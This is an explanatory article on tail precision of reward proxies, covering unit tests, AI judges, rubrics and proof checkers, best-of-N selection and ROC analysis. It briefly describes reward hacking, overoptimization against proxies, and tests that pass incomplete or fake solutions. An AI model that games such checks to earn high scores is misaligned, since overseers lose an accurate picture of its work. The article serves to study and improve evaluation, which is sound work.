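# Tail precision of reward proxies: how often high-scoring outputs are correct

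## What are reward proxies, and how are their scores used?

A reward proxy is an automatic score that stands in for the true quality of an AI system's output. The score may come from software tests, a second AI model or a program that checks mathematical proofs. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use these scores to train models and to choose among a trained model's answers. Researchers usually call a proxy a verifier if it is meant to judge whether an output is correct.

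A reward proxy's mistakes do the most harm among its highest-scoring outputs, because those outputs reach a user or shape the next round of training. This makes it useful to measure tail precision, the share of outputs scoring at or above a threshold that are correct.

### Why experts cannot check every output

The obvious way to check whether code or medical advice is right is to ask an expert in the field. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of open-source projects (the people who decide which changes go into the software) by the hour to review 296 AI-written patches, or pull requests. Even these reviews were noisy. When METR mixed in human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers said they would merge only about 68% of them.

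Selection and training use far more scores than a few hundred reviews can provide. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, more than a million in all, to measure how quality changes as selection gets stricter. They used a large AI model to supply the "true" scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had done the same, citing the expense of human labels.

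Strong AI graders can still be too expensive for routine use. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of grading answers to medical questions. Claude Opus 4.6, one of its reference graders, cost about $133 per 1,000 answers, while Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, cost $0.45. Grading a training run that produces 96,000 answers would therefore cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma. The team did not use its reference graders in training because of the cost, and considered even those graders imperfect.

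Developers use proxies partly because of cost and partly because they can rarely write down a reward that captures exactly the behaviour they want. For the latter reason, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) call the reliance on proxies "largely unavoidable" in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

### The main kinds of proxy

A learned reward model is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, say two summaries of a news article, and have people mark the better one. They then adjust the model until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a gap between two scores r into a probability of preference:

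P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point gap in A's favor corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a two-point gap to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3 back. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would also pass, even though it doesn't sort. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* documents both errors in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects. Some tests enforced details that the task description never mentioned and so rejected working code. Others covered so little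 of the requested feature that incomplete fixes passed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, after having five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks.

Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some of those rejections were for style and code quality, so the share of patches that did not work is smaller than half.

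For questions that no test can settle, developers often use an AI judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to grade one answer or choose between two. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives the example of MT-Bench, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 did the grading. Judges are appealing because they work in any subject. But according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), judges that only read a response often struggle to verify mechanical constraints (a word limit would be one). That paper's system therefore gives its judge a Python interpreter so it can count by running code.

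A rubric score rates an output against a list of weighted criteria. A person or another AI model writes the list, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not. In the scheme that Plesner and colleagues take from HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain has weights of +5 for advising emergency care, +3 for asking about other symptoms and −4 for recommending a drug dose without knowing the patient's history. An answer that advises emergency care and recommends the dose, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125.

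Developers also combine proxies. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the training reward combines an AI judge's scores on five dimensions with strict rule-based checks, in a ratio of nine to one. The rules are meant to limit reward hacking, in which a model's outputs earn high scores without doing what the developers intended.

Of all reward proxies, proof checkers are the closest to perfect. A mathematician or AI model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classifies proof checkers as oracles, meaning verifiers that never pass a wrong answer, and unit tests and AI judges as imperfect.

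The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem someone had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

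The kernel can also contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a missing check, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). It also passed a slightly outdated version of a second, independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean has since added four more checkers, including con-leche, which has a formal proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In November 2026 mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as its creator, Breitner, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). A false pass is still conceivable, but for most purposes one can treat the error rate as zero once somebody has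 read the statement.

### Ranking candidates or accepting them one by one

Stroebl and colleagues distinguish ranking, which selects the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate independently. A proxy used for ranking only has to put the answers to one prompt in the right order, but verification needs a score threshold that means roughly the same thing from one prompt to the next. Training a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt doesn't guarantee such a threshold. For example, a score of 3.2 might belong to an excellent answer to an easy question and a bad answer to a hard one.

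Pass/fail tests cannot show which of two passing programs is better. Ranking always selects a candidate, even if all of them are wrong. With a threshold, a system can return nothing if no candidate scores high enough.

### Four ways to use a score

The simplest use of a score is to accept or reject a single answer. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. If not, it can decline to answer, pass the question to a person, or use rejection sampling, which means generating new answers until one reaches the threshold.

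In best-of-N, the model writes N answers to the same prompt, the proxy scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The method is convenient because the amount of compute is fixed in advance and the N answers can run in parallel. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *ROC-n-reroll* that Anthropic's Claude 4 used best-of-N in a "high compute" mode.

Beam search applies the score before an answer is finished. On a maths problem that needs ten steps of reasoning, for example, the model writes several possible first steps, the proxy scores them, and the system keeps the best four. The model then continues each of those in four different ways, the proxy scores the sixteen results, and the system again keeps the best four. This repeats until the answers are complete. Scoring unfinished answers is harder than grading finished ones because the proxy must estimate whether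 a partial argument will lead to a correct answer. If a promising partial answer gets a low score at step two, the system discards it permanently.

Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model itself. The model answers many training prompts, the proxy scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the altered model. Shang and colleagues describe training as maximizing the expected proxy reward, on the premise that true reward will rise with it. Many developers add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. Best-of-N and beam search leave the model unchanged, but after some weeks of reinforcement learning the proxy may be scoring kinds of answers that the original model hardly ever wrote.

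### Counting a verifier's errors

An invented example introduces the terms used to measure a verifier. A model writes 1,000 answers to one question, and experts determine which are correct. A verifier then scores each answer and compares the score with a threshold t.

| | Score at least t | Score below t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Incorrect | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

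The base rate, π, is the probability that a single answer is correct, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The 160 correct answers that reach the threshold are true positives, and the 80 incorrect answers that reach it are false positives. The true positive rate, T, is the share of correct answers that reach the threshold, which is 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate, F, is the share of incorrect answers that reach it, which is 80 of 800, or 10%.

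In all, 240 of the 1,000 answers pass, so rejection sampling at this threshold would need a little over four draws on average. Dorner and colleagues give the general formula, 1 / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never raise it. If 100 correct and 20 incorrect answers pass at a stricter setting, T is 50% and F is 2.5%. Plotting T against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the bottom-left corner, where no answers pass, to the top-right corner, where all of them do. A verifier that scored at random would give a straight diagonal, with T equal to F, and a perfect one would reach a T of 100% while F was still zero. The strictest thresholds are at the bottom-left end of the curve, where few answers of either kind pass.

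Dorner and colleagues define all of these quantities for one question and one model. This is easy to forget when a verifier is advertised with a single accuracy. The same unit tests can have a low F on one programming problem and a high F on another, and their F can also change with the model that writes the code.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Researchers had long suspected that optimizing too hard against a proxy would make the true results worse, in line with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to supply the "gold" score, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preference labels. They then optimized against the proxies using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning.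 With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy's score kept rising, an effect they called overoptimization.

The gold score came from a model, so the experiment shows two models' scores diverging, and the effect could be larger or smaller with human judges. The experiment also measured average quality rather than the share of top-scoring answers that are correct.

Training the proxy on more data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted their main experiment almost as well, so the exact form is unsettled. On either curve, each further gain takes far more comparisons than the last.

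## What is tail precision, and how does it differ from accuracy?

Written as a probability, tail precision at a score threshold t is

P(correct | score ≥ t)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The tail is the upper end of the scores, so the term fits strict thresholds that few outputs reach. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, it is 160 out of 240, or 67%, at the first threshold and 100 out of 120, or 83%, at the stricter one.

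### Deriving the formula

The calculation needs the base rate π, the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F. A fraction π of a model's outputs are correct, and a fraction T of those pass, so outputs that are both correct and passing make up πT of the total. In the same way, incorrect outputs that pass make up (1 − π)F. Dividing the correct passes by all the passes gives a case of Bayes' rule:

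P(correct | score ≥ t) = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

At the stricter threshold in the example, π is 20%, T is 50% and F is 2.5%. The formula gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%, matching the count.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the same rule in odds, which makes it easier to work out mentally. Passing the verifier multiplies the odds that an output is correct by T/F. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The ratio T/F is 50 / 2.5 = 20, so the odds after passing are 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is again 83%. A verifier that passes correct and incorrect outputs equally often has a ratio of one and leaves the odds unchanged.

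On the ROC curve, T/F is the slope of the straight line from the bottom-left corner to the point for the chosen threshold. A stricter threshold improves precision only if that line gets steeper. Dorner and colleagues prove that it does if the ROC curve is strictly concave, meaning that it bends downward along its whole length. Real verifiers may not have concave curves, so a stricter threshold can make precision worse.

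### Established names and close relatives

The established names for tail precision are precision and positive predictive value, and Dorner and colleagues use both. Tail precision is also the accuracy of rejection sampling, because that method returns a random output from among those that pass.

Several recent papers measure something close to tail precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus the base rate, which is the improvement expected from rejection sampling, where the system keeps sampling until an answer passes. The predicted gain tracked the actual improvement across 144 pairings of a model that solves problems with a model that checks them, and it did so more closely with ten attempts allowed than with three.

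*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank calibration curve, Q(u), which is the share of outputs at score quantile u that are correct, where u = 1 is the highest score. Its tail excess is the average of Q(u) over a top band of scores, minus the base rate. For one prompt with right-or-wrong answers, tail precision over the top 1% is therefore the base rate plus the top-1% excess.

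In *Theoria* (2026), Saldivar and Slivinski use the term certified precision for a system that either certifies an answer or declines to give one. If the system certifies C answers and M of them are correct, its certified precision is M/C.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies accuracy in the high-reward region, meaning how well a proxy orders the very best responses. The difference from tail precision matters for work such as essays, which vary in quality. Suppose a proxy picks out the best tenth of responses perfectly but ranks them in reverse. If "correct" means belonging to the best tenth, tail precision at that threshold is 100%, yet the top-scoring response is the worst of that tenth. One of the paper's simulated proxies has this fault, and the win rate of the model trained on it falls as optimization gets stronger. Tail precision suits tasks with a clear line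 between right and wrong.

### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

The usual measures can miss a large difference between verifiers, as an invented example shows. A model writes 10,000 outputs for one prompt, and 2,000 are correct. Verifiers A and B each accept their 2,600 highest-scoring outputs, of which 1,800 are correct. They differ only in how they order the outputs they accept. Of the 100 outputs each verifier scores highest, 98 are correct for A and 40 for B.

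| Measure | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, accepting the top 2,600 | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate, accepting the top 2,600 | 10% | 10% |
| Precision, accepting the top 2,600 | 69% | 69% |
| AUC | 0.902 | 0.898 |
| Accuracy, accepting the top 100 | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| False positive rate, accepting the top 100 | 0.025% | 0.75% |
| Precision, accepting the top 100 | 98% | 40% |

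The AUC figures hold if scores are in random order within each of three bands: the top 100, the next 2,500 and the remaining 7,400. A system that returns a random one of the 2,600 accepted outputs would do equally well with either verifier, but one that returns the highest-scoring of several hundred outputs would do far better with A.

**Accuracy** counts all of a verifier's decisions, including rejections. Of the 9,000 right decisions that each verifier makes at the lenient threshold, 7,200 are rejections of incorrect outputs, which no user would have seen. At the strict threshold, a verifier that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 80%, slightly higher than B's and one point lower than A's.

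Lu and colleagues found that accuracy can mislead with real models too. Across 21 models, better problem solvers tended to be more accurate verifiers. But when models checked their own solutions, the better solvers gained no more from it than the weaker ones. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, which the overall accuracy figure did not show.

**AUC and rank accuracy** are equal for a single prompt if ties count as half. Both give the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The example has 2,000 × 8,000, or 16 million, such pairs, and fewer than 5% of them include one of the top 100 outputs, so both measures depend almost entirely on the order of the other 9,900.

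The two kinds of measure disagreed in an experiment by Gui and colleagues. They had reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, and in one condition they paired the answers with the wrong questions. In that condition, a Skywork reward model had a higher rank accuracy than a Tulu model (0.639 against 0.613), but a lower tail excess in the top 1% of scores (0.5 percentage points against 2.3). With the right questions, Skywork was ahead on both measures. The differences are small and the condition is artificial, so the experiment shows only that the measures can disagree, not that they usually do.

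**The false positive rate** is the share of incorrect outputs that are accepted. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are incorrect, which is one minus precision. B's false positive rate at the strict threshold is only 0.75%, or 60 of 8,000 incorrect outputs. Only 40 correct outputs are accepted with them, so B's precision is 40%.

Q(u) describes a single point in the ranking, while tail precision averages over everything above the threshold. On average, B's Q(u) is about 3% in the bottom band, 70% in the middle band and 40% in the top band. Its tail precision of 69% at the lenient threshold doesn't show the drop from the middle band to the top. Averaging can hide a similar drop at any threshold, however strict, if the scores above it still vary.

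Some scores have a maximum, which limits how strict a threshold can be. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) built a checker for questions about cause and effect that runs six tests on a model's reasoning and gives a point for each one passed. In an audit of 2,376 attempts, 585 got all six points and 51 of those were wrong, so tail precision at the maximum score was 91%. In most of the 51, the estimated effect was too close to the cutoff in the question for the checker's numerical tolerance to settle the answer. Because the threshold could not be raised further, the team added two more conditions, and no incorrect attempt met them all.

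### What precision leaves out

Tail precision covers only the outputs that pass, so a verifier can have high precision and still reject many correct answers. Its recall (T) would then be low. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, rule-based programs that compare a maths answer with a reference solution have a precision of at least 99%. Their average recall is between 86% and 93% in maths, but only between 35% and 58% on general science questions. Many of the rejected answers are right but written in a different notation or format.

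Precision figures are also hard to compare if one verifier accepts many more outputs than another. Saldivar and Slivinski tested their system on 185 expert-level questions. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. The underlying model, answering every question, got 84% right. They also had two general-purpose AI judges give each answer a confidence score, and took each judge's 105 highest-scoring answers. Of these, 97 were correct for one judge and 98 for the other, so the system had no advantage in precision at equal coverage. When one of the judges could choose which answers to certify, it certified 148, 43 more than the system, with nearly the same precision (90.5%).

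### The effect of the base rate

A verifier with fixed error rates can have high precision on an easy problem and low precision on a hard one. Suppose a verifier passes 60% of correct outputs and 1% of incorrect ones, and a model produces 10,000 outputs, 20% of which are correct. Then 1,200 of the 2,000 correct outputs pass, along with 80 of the 8,000 incorrect ones. Of the 1,280 outputs that pass, 1,200 are correct, so precision is about 94%.

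On a harder problem with a base rate of 1%, only 100 of the 10,000 outputs are correct, and 60 of them pass. At the same F, 99 of the 9,900 incorrect outputs also pass. Precision is about 38%, even though the verifier's error rates haven't changed. For the same reason, most positive results can be false when doctors screen for a rare disease.

The odds form shows how large T/F must be to keep the same precision when the base rate falls. At a base rate of 20%, a T/F of 60 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 15 to 1. At 1%, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so reaching 15 to 1 takes a T/F of nearly 1,500. With T still at 60%, F would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04%. This makes it difficult to solve hard problems by sampling many answers and filtering them, because the problems that need the most samples also need the most reliable filter.

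### Why pooled precision can hide failures on hard prompts

Evaluators often pool outputs from many prompts and calculate a single precision. Suppose half the prompts in a test set are easy, with a base rate of 50%, and half are hard, with a base rate of 1%. The model writes 1,000 outputs for each prompt, and the verifier again has a T of 60% and an F of 1%.

On average, 305 outputs pass for an easy prompt and 300 of them are correct, a precision of 98%. For a hard prompt, about 16 pass and 6 are correct, or 38%. Pooling all the passing outputs gives a precision of 95%, because the easy prompts supply about 95% of them. But a system that samples until an answer passes returns one answer per prompt, whether the prompt is easy or hard, so only about 68% of its answers would be correct.

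Real verifiers may do worse than this on hard prompts, because T tends to fall as well. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 language models checked one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The models recognized correct answers less often on harder problems, but their ability to catch incorrect ones showed no clear trend. One reason is that a checking model often solves the problem itself and compares the two answers. On hard problems its own answer is more likely to be wrong, which can lead it to reject a correct one. If T in the example fell to 30% on the hard prompts, precision there would drop from 38% to 23%.

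Pooling can also make a verifier look good at telling right from wrong when it has partly learned to tell easy prompts from hard ones. In an extreme case, a proxy would give the same high score to every answer to an easy prompt and the same low score to every answer to a hard one. If 90% of answers to easy prompts and 10% of answers to hard prompts are correct, the top-scoring half of the pooled outputs has a precision of 90%. But because all answers to the same prompt get the same score, using the proxy to choose among them would be no better than picking at random.

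A milder version appears in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), where Iyengar examines an AI verifier that scores patches for real software projects. Tasks the coding agent solved more often also tended to get higher average scores. The verifier's AUC was 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks, so part of the pooled AUC came from higher scores on easier tasks.

Pooled precision is still the right figure for a system that answers each question once and withholds low-scoring answers, because its users care about the share of released answers that are correct. For a system that chooses among many answers to the same prompt, the right figure is precision calculated within each prompt and then averaged across prompts.

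### Precision depends on the model, the proxy and the task

Changing the model that writes the answers changes the base rate and usually the verifier's error rates too. Zhou and colleagues found that in maths, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so F rose from 32% to 83%. Weaker models tend to make visible mistakes such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones more often make an early error and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot.

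Precision can rise even as the verifier becomes less useful. Suppose T is 95% for both models, and the base rate is 30% for the weaker one and 60% for the stronger one. The verifier lifts the weaker model's answers from 30% to 56% correct, and the stronger model's from 60% to 63%. The stronger model's precision is higher, but almost all of it comes from the base rate. This is a good reason to report the base rate, or the gain over it, with any precision figure.

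Unit tests have the same problem, even though they never change. Iyengar compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with more thorough ones. The original tests passed 1.5% of the incorrect programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

Developers can correct for some of this by moving the threshold if the proxy gives a numerical score, but a pass/fail test has no threshold to move. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models scoring answers from a smaller and a larger Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When he reset the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still did so, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers had scored higher in general, whether correct or wrong.

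Lu and colleagues found that verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, and that verification usually helped most when the verifier and the generating model came from different families. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues for measuring false positives on the generating model's own mistakes. A verifier might catch nearly all artificial errors and still miss the ones that the generating model tends to make.

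Which of two proxies is better can depend on the task. Iyengar also tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weaker verifiers, on answers from a single Llama model. On competition maths, Weaver's top-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's top choice was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to one judge.

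For the same reason, public leaderboards are a weak guide to which reward model will produce the better trained model. Shang and colleagues compared rank accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, with rank accuracy on prompts from the model's own training set. Accuracy on RewardBench2 was a much worse predictor of the training results and correlated negatively with them.

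## Why do stronger searches depend more on the highest scores?

Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one is correct, but also the chance that a wrong one gets a very high score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a competition between the correct and wrong answers. If a model with a base rate of 20% writes 64 answers, about 13 are correct and 51 are wrong. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest score among the 13 is higher than the highest score among the 51, and the other 62 scores make no difference. As N grows, both highest scores move further into the tail.

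### Where the winner ranks

We can measure how far into the tail the winner lies by replacing each score with its quantile u, the share of the model's possible answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. If no two answers tie, a random answer's u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The winner's quantile is below u only if all N answers are below u. Each answer has a probability u of that, and the answers are independent, so the probability for all of them is u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

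N·u^(N−1)

For N = 1 the density is flat, because the only answer is always selected. For N = 64 the density is 64 at the top and less than one everywhere below the 93rd percentile, so best-of-64 returns answers in that lower range less often than a random pick would.

The winner comes from the top fraction δ of scores unless all N answers fall outside it, so the probability of a winner from that fraction is 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For the top 1% and N = 64, this is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. Gui and colleagues round this to half, though reaching 50% takes 69 answers.

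| N | Winners from the top 10% | From the top 1% | From the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 512 | over 99.9% | 99% | 40% |

The share is roughly Nδ while N is much smaller than 1/δ, and it reaches about 63% when N equals 1/δ. Gui and colleagues prove that a change confined to the top δ of scores cannot change best-of-N accuracy by more than this share. A fault in the top 0.1% can therefore lower accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points at N = 16, which is too little for most tests to detect, but by as much as 40 points at N = 512.

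### From the winner's rank to accuracy

Weighting the rank calibration curve Q(u), the share of outputs at quantile u that are correct, by how often the winner lands at each quantile gives the accuracy of best-of-N:

accuracy = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Gui and colleagues credit this identity to Khalaf and colleagues. It gives the expected results in two simple cases. With N = 1, it gives the average of Q, which is the base rate π. With a perfect verifier, Q is zero up to quantile 1 − π and one above it, so the integral is 1 − (1 − π)^N. This is pass@N, the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct, and it is the highest accuracy any selection method can reach.

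The formula uses only ranks, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect the result as long as their order stays the same. As Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy that is wrong by the same constant on every output still selects the same output as one with no error.

Verifiers A and B from the earlier example illustrate the identity. If we treat Q as constant within each of their three score bands, it is 2.7% for both verifiers in the bottom 74% of scores. In the next 25%, it is 68.1% for A and 70.4% for B. In the top 1%, it is 98% for A and 40% for B.

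With bands, the integral becomes a short sum, which Iyengar also derives. The winner falls between quantiles a and b with probability b^N − a^N, and each band contributes that probability times its precision to the overall accuracy. At N = 64, the winner almost never comes from the bottom band. It comes from the middle band 52.6% of the time and the top band 47.4%. A's accuracy is therefore 0.526 × 68.1% + 0.474 × 98%, or 82%, and B's is 0.526 × 70.4% + 0.474 × 40%, or 56%.

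| N | Perfect verifier (pass@N) | Verifier A | Verifier B | A or B as a pass/fail test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| 16 | 97% | 72% | 65% | 69% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 82% | 56% | 69% |
| 512 | over 99.9% | 98% | 40% | 69% |

The two verifiers differ by less than one percentage point at N = 4 but by 58 points at N = 512, although their AUCs are nearly equal.

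B's accuracy peaks at 65.4% when N = 14, and a second formula from Gui and colleagues explains why it then falls. An extra sample changes the result only if it outscores the current best. If Q jumps at some quantile u, the extra sample moves the selected answer across the jump when the highest-scoring of the first N answers is below u and the new one is above it, which has probability u^N·(1 − u). For B, Q rises by 67.7 points at u = 0.74 and drops by 30.4 points at u = 0.99. The second sample has a 19% chance of crossing the rise and a 1% chance of crossing the drop, so on average it adds 13.0 points and subtracts 0.3. The fifteenth sample has only a 0.38% chance of crossing the rise, because the selected answer is nearly always past it already, and a 0.87% chance of crossing the drop, so the expected loss slightly exceeds the expected gain.

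### Pass/fail verifiers and averages over prompts

The last column of the table shows accuracy when either verifier reports only whether an output is among its top 2,600 and the system picks at random from those that pass. Accuracy then levels off at 69%, the precision at that threshold, because extra samples only raise the chance that at least one output passes. With the full scores, accuracy at N = 512 is 29 points above that level for A and 29 points below it for B.

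*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how low this ceiling can be. The experimenters drew 32 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. With a perfect pass/fail verifier, best-of-32 was right 77% of the time, the same as pass@32. When they flipped 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53%. With 30% flipped it was 29%, and with 50% flipped it was 21%, no better than returning a single answer. Accuracy was also 21% with a verifier that checked only the answer's format.

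A verifier that is right 90% of the time can still have low precision, because precision falls as correct answers become rarer. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (T) and 10% of incorrect ones (F), its precision is 69% on a question that the model gets right one time in five, but only 16% on one that it gets right one time in fifty.

The quantile identity also holds for an average over many prompts, provided that Q is averaged too, using each answer's rank within its own prompt. But the average can hide opposite trends. Suppose half of the prompts in a test set behave like A and half like B. As N increases from 16 to 512, accuracy rises from 72% to 98% on one half and falls from 65% to 40% on the other, while average accuracy is 69% at N = 16, 64 and 512. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that extra samples no longer affected accuracy.

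### The same result on the ROC curve

Dorner and colleagues reach the same conclusions from the ROC curve, and they distinguish the parts of the curve that matter at small N from those that matter at large N.

With two samples, both are correct with probability π², and the system then returns a correct answer whatever the scores are. With probability 2π(1 − π) there is one of each. The correct one wins with a probability equal to the AUC, since that is what the AUC measures. Adding the two cases and subtracting π gives the gain from the second sample:

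gain = 2π(1 − π)(AUC − ½)

AUC is the only property of the verifier that affects the gain here. A verifier that scores at random has an AUC of ½ and gains nothing, while a perfect one gains π(1 − π), or 16 points at a base rate of 20%. Verifier A gains 12.9 points and verifier B gains 12.7.

For very large N, what counts is the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom-left corner, where the thresholds are strictest. Dorner and colleagues write this slope as T′(0) and prove that the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

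T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + 1 − π)

This is the formula for tail precision with the ratio T/F replaced by the value it approaches at the strictest thresholds. Rejection sampling approaches the same limit as its threshold rises.

Accepting B's top band of 100 outputs gives a T of 2% and an F of 0.75%. The scores within the band are in random order, so the curve is a straight line up to that point, with a slope of 2 / 0.75, or 2.67. The limit is therefore 0.533 / (0.533 + 0.8), or 40%, which matches the table. For A, the slope is 4.9 / 0.025, or 196, and the limit is 98%.

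As the number of samples grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% if some correct answers score higher than every incorrect one. But correct and incorrect answers can tie for the highest score, as easily happens when an AI judge gives marks out of ten. Iyengar shows that accuracy then approaches the precision of the highest score that occurs. For example, if 85% of the answers that receive a ten are correct, accuracy approaches 85%.

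Between these extremes the whole curve matters. A wrong answer wins if it outscores the other N − 1. Let ψ(F) be the probability that a random answer scores below the threshold whose false positive rate is F. All the others score below that threshold with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Averaging over the possible positions of the wrong answer, and allowing for N candidates that are each wrong with probability 1 − π, gives Dorner and colleagues' general formula:

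accuracy = 1 − (1 − π)·N·∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

ψ is largest at strict thresholds, where nearly every answer scores below them. When N is large, raising ψ to the power N − 1 makes most of the integral come from those thresholds.

### Why a concave ROC curve rules out decline

Multiplying the slope of the ROC curve at any point by the base-rate odds gives the odds that an output with that score is correct. From the strictest thresholds to the most lenient, A's slope is 196 in the top band, 8.5 in the middle band and 0.11 in the bottom band, so its curve keeps getting flatter and is concave. B's slopes are 2.67, 9.5 and 0.11, so its curve gets steeper before it flattens.

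If the ROC curve is concave, Q never falls as the score rises. An extra sample replaces the current top-scoring answer only if it scores higher, and it is then at least as likely to be correct, so adding samples cannot lower accuracy. When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N can therefore get worse with more samples only if part of the ROC curve is not concave, as Dorner and colleagues point out.

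A non-concave stretch does not always lower accuracy. Gui and colleagues prove that the accuracy curve has no more turning points than Q, and it may have fewer. A dip in Q halfway up the ranking may not show in the accuracy curve, because few winners land there at small N and almost none at large N. But a fall in Q at the very top always lowers accuracy once N is large enough, although perhaps only at values of N that nobody would use.

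### Why small N cannot predict large N

The gain from a second sample depends on how well the verifier orders typical pairs of answers, while accuracy in the long run depends on its very highest scores. Neither determines the other, so Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns: accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They expect it to end at 0% or 100% in nearly all practical cases, because the scores of either the correct or the incorrect answers usually extend higher. But accuracy routinely levels off in between when scores have a maximum, though their expectation may hold for finely graded scores.

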